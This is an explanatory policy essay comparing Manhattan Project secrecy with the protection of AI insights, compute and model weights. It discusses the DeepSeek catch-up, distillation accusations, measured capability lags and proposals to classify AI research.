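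This assumes that the old rate, which RAND was still using in 2026, has not changed. It also assumes that the rival has learned none of the leader's methods from those 18 months, which is unlikely because insights leak. Finally, it assumes that an insight saves every laboratory the same fraction of its compute. Epoch AI notes that some innovations, including the transformer, save more at larger scale, so a small laboratory would lose less by not having them. The rate is also an average, so it doesn't show big jumps such as the arrival of reasoning models.

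Even with these generous assumptions, a factor of 4.8 is smaller than some existing gaps in compute. By Epoch AI's figures, the American company Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. RAND's researchers report that the compute used to train leading models has been growing about fivefold a year. At that pace, a rival could make up for the 18 months of missing insights with about one year's growth in compute, if the leader made no progress in the meantime.

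### Tacit know-how

Making a known method work takes experience, which teaches researchers which ideas deserve an expensive test and how to tell when a training run is going wrong. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final training run of its V3 model, but this excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by RAND put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, according to Epoch AI. If copying a leader's methods were enough, they could skip most of those experiments.

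This resembles how British and Soviet engineers had to reinvent much of what Los Alamos knew. But AI researchers can carry their skills to a competitor far more easily than weapons designers could. Some have moved from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, to the smaller French company Mistral AI. Others move to the richest laboratories, so these moves don't only help companies that are behind. A lot of AI know-how also ends up as code, which a thief can copy, unlike the skill of machining plutonium.

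### Compute

Compute is the part of an AI system most like fissile material. It is physical and expensive, and a laboratory can't do without it. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, much as Groves tried to buy up the world's uranium ore. When these restrictions work, they stop a rival from buying the chips. They don't keep anything secret, because everybody knows which chips are best and who sells them.

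Compute differs from plutonium in three ways. Physics fixes how much plutonium a bomb of a given design needs, but the compute needed for a given AI result keeps falling. At RAND's rate, it falls to an eighth in two years. Chips are also commercial goods, and Chinese companies can smuggle them or rent them through foreign data centers. Finally, a country with half the plutonium it needs can't build a bomb, but a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's chips can still build a good, though probably weaker, model.

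### Model weights

Klaus Fuchs could give the Soviets a description of a bomb, but not the plutonium to build it. Even if he had stolen a whole bomb, they would have had only one. Someone who steals a model's weights has a finished product and can copy it at almost no cost, while the owner still has the original. The file may be terabytes in size, but AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that copying it would be trivial for anyone with unrestricted access.

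Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it, and the model will become outdated. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore think some insights are more valuable than any single set of weights. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who stole this method before it was published could have improved every model they trained afterwards, though they would have needed their own compute, data and engineers, which a thief of weights mostly wouldn't need.

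Weights are easier to guard than insights because a company can keep them on a few well-protected servers. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's earlier study of weight security, told AI Frontiers that most laboratory staff don't need direct access to a leading model's full weights. But a company has to connect the model to the internet to sell it. Nevo said there was no reliable way to do this and be sure that nobody could extract the weights. Researchers had already recovered part of one OpenAI model just by sending it queries.

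Some companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Other companies can keep their weights secret until their security first fails, but an owner can't take weights back once they have been published or stolen.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. A reasoning model works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on several public tests. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much compute to train as o1, though its figure for o1 is largely a guess.

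DeepSeek could get much of what it needed from published work. By 2022, researchers had shown that models solve more problems when prompted to write out their steps, and had trained separate models to check solutions to math problems. OpenAI also announced that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which means letting a model try things and rewarding success. But it kept the details of the training secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users.

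Rivals could infer more from the product. Anyone using o1 could see that it spent longer on a question and that the extra time improved its answers to hard ones. RAND's researchers cite the concept of a reasoning model as an insight that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer.

DeepSeek also made discoveries of its own. It published its reinforcement-learning algorithm, GRPO, in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek explained how it had taught a model to reason by rewarding it for correct answers to problems that a program could check. It released the weights as well, so anyone could study both the method and the result.

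The disputed part is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek trained on o1's outputs. If so, DeepSeek could have collected o1's answers far more easily than o1's hidden reasoning. Epoch AI also argues that a model usually needs large-scale trial and error of its own to reason well across many kinds of task. Distillation may have saved DeepSeek time but probably can't account for R1 by itself.

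R1's test scores also made the catch-up look more complete than it was. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but they think the Chinese models of mid-2026 can do many of the coding tasks that businesses pay American companies for.

### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

Distillation gets around both security and secrecy, because the copier only needs to ask the stronger model questions. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a typical case. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that they had selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve a model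 from the Chinese company Alibaba. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on the leaders.

Epoch AI judges, on patchy evidence, that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks, and by much more on narrow ones. It works less well as the student model gets smaller. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition. After training on R1's outputs, a student model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the weights) scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Distillation mainly helps a laboratory catch up with the leaders. The laboratory would need new ideas or more compute to overtake them.

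By April 2026 Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling from the outputs of its Claude models, according to Epoch AI. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to train competitors. In July, American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators, warning that some of this distillation could amount to intellectual property theft. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments. In September, AsiaOne reports, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

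The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since American officials want to justify tighter controls and Chinese developers want credit for their work. Epoch AI's estimate falls in between, with distillation probably shrinking a tenfold disadvantage in compute several times over without closing it. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers, in turn, now build products on Chinese open models.

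### How far behind the followers are

Evaluators usually measure a follower's lag as the time since the leaders reached the follower's current level. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. In 1945, Groves and the scientists were trying to forecast the forward-looking gap, which is the time a follower will need to reach the leaders' present level.

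The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, an OpenAI model released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own choice of tests implied a lag of only two months. Part of the difference comes from CAISI's use of private tests, which developers can't see in advance. On one that involved rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and OpenAI's newest model scored 78 percent. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 tests, also found much longer lags on private tests than on public ones.

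Between January and May 2026, Epoch AI compared the leading closed models with open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese. Two later measurements cover only cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) produced one, and the newest, from October 16, appears in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Evaluator | What it compared | Lag |
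|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Leading Chinese model, five fields | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter test |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| UK AISI | Open-weight models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
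| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The real gap may be larger than these figures suggest, because leading companies don't always release their best models. The gap also varies by task. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the leading American models in one kind of coding test. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below the newest leading models at cyber tasks.

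A rough calculation suggests that the shortage of chips could account for the whole lag. If better methods triple the value of compute each year, and compute itself grows fivefold, the leaders' effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year. A laboratory that knew all their methods but had a tenth of their compute would then trail them by about ten months. Most of the measured lags are shorter than that, perhaps because of distillation and good engineering. There is little sign that secret insights add many months to the lag, though the calculation is only a rough indication because the tenfold gap describes a few companies' total compute, not the training of particular models.

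A lag of a few months can still be useful. UK AISI describes it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare by fixing weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Defenders may not have long. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

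## How has the atomic episode been used in arguments about AI?

People draw opposite lessons about AI from the atomic bomb. Some want the government to guard AI laboratories as the Army guarded Los Alamos. Others think guarding them is pointless, because the Soviet Union got the bomb anyway. A few have considered copying the secrecy law of 1946, but a historian who has studied it closely advises caution.

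### Guarding laboratories like Los Alamos

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a lockdown in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wanted companies and the government to protect both model weights and algorithmic insights from China. He thought American companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do a human researcher's job, by about 2027. He expected AGI to then speed up AI research, and thought superintelligence could follow quickly.

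His argument depends on the insights being valuable. He estimated that better methods made compute about three times as effective each year, before counting other improvements. The methods an American laboratory developed on the way to AGI could therefore help a Chinese rival as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. He thought these methods were certain to leak without better security, because thousands of people had access and staff gossiped at parties. He predicted the key breakthroughs would reach China within 12 to 24 months.

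Aschenbrenner took his historical example from before the Manhattan Project. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Leo Szilard wanted the result kept secret, and Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. Early in 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe made a faulty measurement and concluded that graphite would not work. He had no published American figure to check it against. The Germans turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of, and Aschenbrenner thinks this doomed their project.

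This is a good example of secrecy working, but it depended on a mistake by the rival, and that mistake may have mattered less than he suggests. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, soon pointed to impurities as the cause, and army officials thought purer graphite would cost too much. Many AI laboratories can test a training method for themselves, so one wrong result is unlikely to mislead all of them for years.

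Aschenbrenner's forecast also does not fit well with how China's reasoning models were developed. He named reinforcement learning among the secrets that American laboratories had to protect, but DeepSeek had published its own reinforcement learning algorithm four months before his essay came out. Tighter security at OpenAI could not have prevented that. He could reply that a rival who discovers some methods will not discover all of them, and that nobody can independently discover a particular set of weights. That is a better argument for protecting weights than for protecting methods, although he considered methods the more urgent problem.

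A Manhattan Project for AI would also have to be kept secure. In AI Frontiers, Philip Tschirhart and Nick Stockton (2025) asked what such a project would need. The original Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. A government background check can now take months or years, and by some measures nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China, so an AI project might be unable to clear many of the people it wanted. It would also have to compete with private companies for staff. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told them that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead.

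Los Alamos is a mixed precedent. It had fences, cover stories and monitored mail, but it still employed the Soviet spies Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall. Fewer than one in a thousand Manhattan Project workers spied for the Soviet Union, but they were enough to compromise the project's secrecy. Stricter vetting can also backfire. In 1955 the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer, on unproven suspicions, and he later led China's missile program.

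Aschenbrenner answers that security doesn't have to be perfect, only better than China's current efforts to defeat it. He points to trading firms that protect ideas an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour. He also argues that if good security slows a country's laboratories by 10 percent, the country still keeps most of its progress as a lead, whereas without security it keeps none. This is convincing if rivals catch up mainly through leaks, but if they rely mostly on their own research and distillation, security slows the laboratories while protecting little of their lead.

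Finally, the time gained has to be useful. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years would let the leader spend perhaps six extra months making a superintelligent system safe, while a lead of one or two months would leave no time for that. The Korean War offers some evidence that a short delay can matter. Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion in 1948 but agreed in 1950. Some historians think he agreed partly because he expected his new bomb to deter the Americans. The Communist victory in China had also changed his position by then, so it isn't clear that a later Soviet bomb would have prevented the war.

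Theorists disagree about whether a longer lead makes an AI race safer. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a model in which the danger is greatest when competitors are hostile, know each other's progress and are nearly tied. In a later model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a hostile competitor that is far behind may take the most risks, since neglecting safety is its only chance of winning.

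### The case that secrecy is futile

Ben Horowitz, who runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz with Marc Andreessen, told the newsletter writer AWG in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (February 2026) that classifying physics "didn't work". He said the Russians still obtained the whole bomb "part for part", including its trigger mechanism, and called restricting knowledge a very dangerous idea in general.

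The Soviet bomb shows that secrecy did not keep the weapon from the Soviets, but it does not show that secrecy failed to delay them. To establish that, Horowitz would have to show that the Soviets would have been no faster if the United States had published its designs. His own example weakens his case, since Soviet spies went to the trouble of getting the design because the Americans had not published it.

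In a passage Aschenbrenner quotes, Horowitz's partner Andreessen assumes that spies have penetrated every American AI lab and that China downloads the labs' research and code every night. Aschenbrenner takes this as a reason to improve security, but someone who thinks security can't be improved enough could take it as a reason to stop trying.

The atomic scientists also thought secrecy would fail, but they wanted to replace it with international control, not just open publication. In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of that proposal to the United Nations on behalf of the United States. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or manage uranium mines and the plants that made fissile material, and inspectors would look for hidden ones. The United States would release its information in stages and give up its bombs once the controls were working.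 The plan therefore kept some information secret for a while and otherwise relied on controlling material.

The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first, and the plan failed. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied it in 2021 for lessons about powerful technologies. They found that such radical schemes can win broad support, but that the support may be fragile or cynical. They also suggest that the exposure of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviets, made Americans less willing to hand control to an international body. Rindzevičiūtė and the other reviewers disagree about whether the plan ever had a chance. Two treat international control as a real alternative to the secrecy that followed, while Rindzevičiūtė thinks Soviet support was very unlikely, given Stalin's paranoia and the Soviet scientists' determination to catch up.

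The scientists thought the bomb was too dangerous to leave uncontrolled, so they saw the weakness of secrecy as a reason to find stronger controls. Anyone who cites the scientists against AI secrecy has to address that part of their argument. Horowitz could reply that AI isn't dangerous in that way, but then the history of the bomb is much weaker evidence about AI.

### Could AI research be "born secret"?

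In December 2024 Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss about meetings he had with Biden administration officials that May. He said he objected that nobody could restrict mathematics that was already public. By his account, officials answered that during the Cold War the government had classified whole areas of physics, which then "went dark", and that it could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reports that he called the meetings "absolutely horrifying" and that they helped persuade him to endorse Donald Trump.

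Horowitz remembers the exchange slightly differently. He told AWG that he had raised the point about mathematics himself, and that an official replied that the government had done this to nuclear physics in the 1940s and that some of it was still classified. In both versions the official describes a power the government has, not a plan to use it. Horowitz's version is also more accurate historically, because the government kept bomb design and much of the work on fissile material secret, but physicists later discovered quarks and the Higgs boson in the open. Horowitz wonders whether classification explains why fundamental physics has slowed down, though he says he doesn't know what remains classified.

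The story depends on the accounts of two investors who had political reasons to tell it. Andreessen had given at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. TechCrunch reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he had been in meetings with the Biden administration and had never heard a plan to let only a few companies build AI. His statement disputes another part of Andreessen's account and doesn't settle whether anybody made the remark about physics. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, replied "True" to Andreessen's account, but Sacks had not worked for Biden.

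Whatever the officials said, lawyers and researchers have since taken the idea of classifying AI research seriously. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) used the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent to examine how American courts would treat a law that let agencies classify AI research, even research done outside government. They suggested that the Act's secrecy rules may have helped limit the bomb to nine countries and keep it away from terrorists. But the difficulty of making fissile material explains this at least as well, and a secrecy law for AI methods would not have the help of a similar barrier.

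The First Amendment is a bigger problem. Classifying research would be a prior restraint, meaning that the government stops people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. Courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional unless publication threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm, which is hard to show for a training method with thousands of ordinary uses. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein successfully challenged export rules that stopped him from freely publishing an encryption program, although the case never reached the Supreme Court and doesn't bind other courts. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights, so a born-secret law would be weakest against ideas, which it was invented to control.

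Existing law may already cover some of what AI models produce. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, consider a model that explains how to build a nuclear weapon. They look to a 1979 case in which the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine, over an article about the hydrogen bomb. The writer had used public sources and interviews, but a judge blocked the article, accepting that putting known facts together for the first time could be dangerous. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on the "born secret" doctrine.

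If a model did the same, its answer could count as Restricted Data. The weights of an open-weight model might also be born secret, because users could extract the information and the developer couldn't recall the file. The owner of a closed model could at least filter its answers. Zhang and Henderson also doubt that restricting information will remain the best approach once ordinary people can use models capable of reconstructing nuclear secrets. In July 2026, Reps. Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy proposed that the Energy Department test advanced models for this risk, according to Jacobs's office (*Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026). Their bill concerns nuclear information in AI models, a much narrower matter than making AI research secret.

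Some writers draw the opposite lesson from the same law. The National Interest (2025) presents the 1954 revision of the Atomic Energy Act, which opened nuclear power to private companies, as a model for AI rules that encourage commercial development.

When the US government did restrict two AI models, it used a different law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including foreigners inside the United States and the company's non-citizen employees, Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* says that Andreessen and Horowitz had backed Trump to prevent this kind of control and were now silent about it. The order restricted access to finished products but left researchers free to discuss the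 methods behind them.

### When secrecy might be justified

How much a spy can take from an AI laboratory depends on what gives the laboratory its lead. If the lead comes from a few abstract ideas, one employee can carry them out in their head, as Fuchs and Hall did with the warning about plutonium. If it comes mainly from having more chips, a stolen idea is less useful, though engineering details could still help. Aschenbrenner argues for urgency on the assumption that a few big ideas are still to come. The importance of compute in recent progress suggests that a lead depends more on chips than on ideas, but one major new idea could change that.

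Alex Wellerstein offers a more general test in *Restricted Data*, his 2021 history of nuclear secrecy. He thinks information might be a candidate for secrecy if others are unlikely to discover it independently, its possible harms are large compared with its benefits, and somebody can control it effectively.

The training method behind reasoning models does badly on this test. DeepSeek developed its own version, so independent discovery was likely. The method makes models better at mathematics and programming as well as hacking, so its harms don't clearly outweigh its benefits. A researcher can explain the basic idea in a few minutes, which makes it very hard to control.

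The weights of a model with strong hacking skills are a better candidate for secrecy. Nobody will produce the same file by accident, although a rival may train a similar model within months. A company can also keep the weights secret and still let people use the model, so the public loses fewer of the benefits than it would if the company hid a scientific discovery. The company can control the weights until someone first steals them. Wellerstein made a related point in an interview with D'Agostino (2021) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. With most technologies, he said, people need skill and equipment to turn written information into something that works, but the code of a computer virus is already the finished technology. Weights are similar, except that people need chips to run them.

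Wellerstein told D'Agostino that using secrecy to slow a country down and buy time for diplomacy was not "a crazy argument", though it was hard to find evidence for it. He is more worried about what happens once a secrecy system exists. About three people probably wrote the Restricted Data clause, and about seven set the guidelines for the whole classification system, guidelines that officials still follow in outline. In his response in the roundtable by Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, he named AI among the fields where people now argue about secrecy and warned that secrecy systems are "easier to create than to un-create". He thinks this is in large part because institutions standardize the rules, enforce them and give them momentum.

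Officials can also see a risk in reversing a decision to keep something secret. Releasing one minor fact usually brings little benefit, and the worst imaginable result is a terrorist with a bomb, so waiting another year always seems sensible. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that this led to too many secrets, most of them probably unimportant, which discouraged public debate and helped the American stockpile grow far larger than most people realized.

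### Secrets kept from Congress and the public

The Manhattan Project kept secrets from Americans as well as from enemies. Groves worried that Congress would discover the enormous budget and cut it off, and Wellerstein lists keeping legislators ignorant as one of the project's main reasons for secrecy. The project was better at this than at stopping Soviet spies. After the war, Groves said that his security force had concentrated more on leaks and indiscretions than on finding disloyal employees.

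AI companies can hide a good deal from legislators too, because they use models internally before releasing them, and release some late or never. Recent state laws require them to disclose some of this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will also require published frameworks, but will allow only 72 hours to report an incident.

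Groves had no comparable obligation to Congress during the war. But SB 53 requires a public report on a new model only when the company releases the model, and the summaries about internal use go to state officials, not to the public. So a company could still have a much stronger model for months before voters heard of it. Mackenzie Arnold of the LawAI institute wants "greater visibility into internal deployments" and federal powers to investigate serious incidents. The head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quoted by Encode, warns that barriers to release would lengthen the time companies have advanced models that independent experts can't examine. A lockdown like the one Aschenbrenner proposes could have the same effect unless it gave outside inspectors access.

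The government has also introduced secrecy into AI testing. In 2026 the White House asked leading laboratories to submit their most powerful models for security tests 30 days before release, and it doesn't plan to publish the details of the framework, according to Semafor. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark used in the tests, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Developers who saw the test questions could train their models to pass the tests, but publishing who runs the tests, what powers the testers have and how a company can appeal wouldn't reveal the questions.
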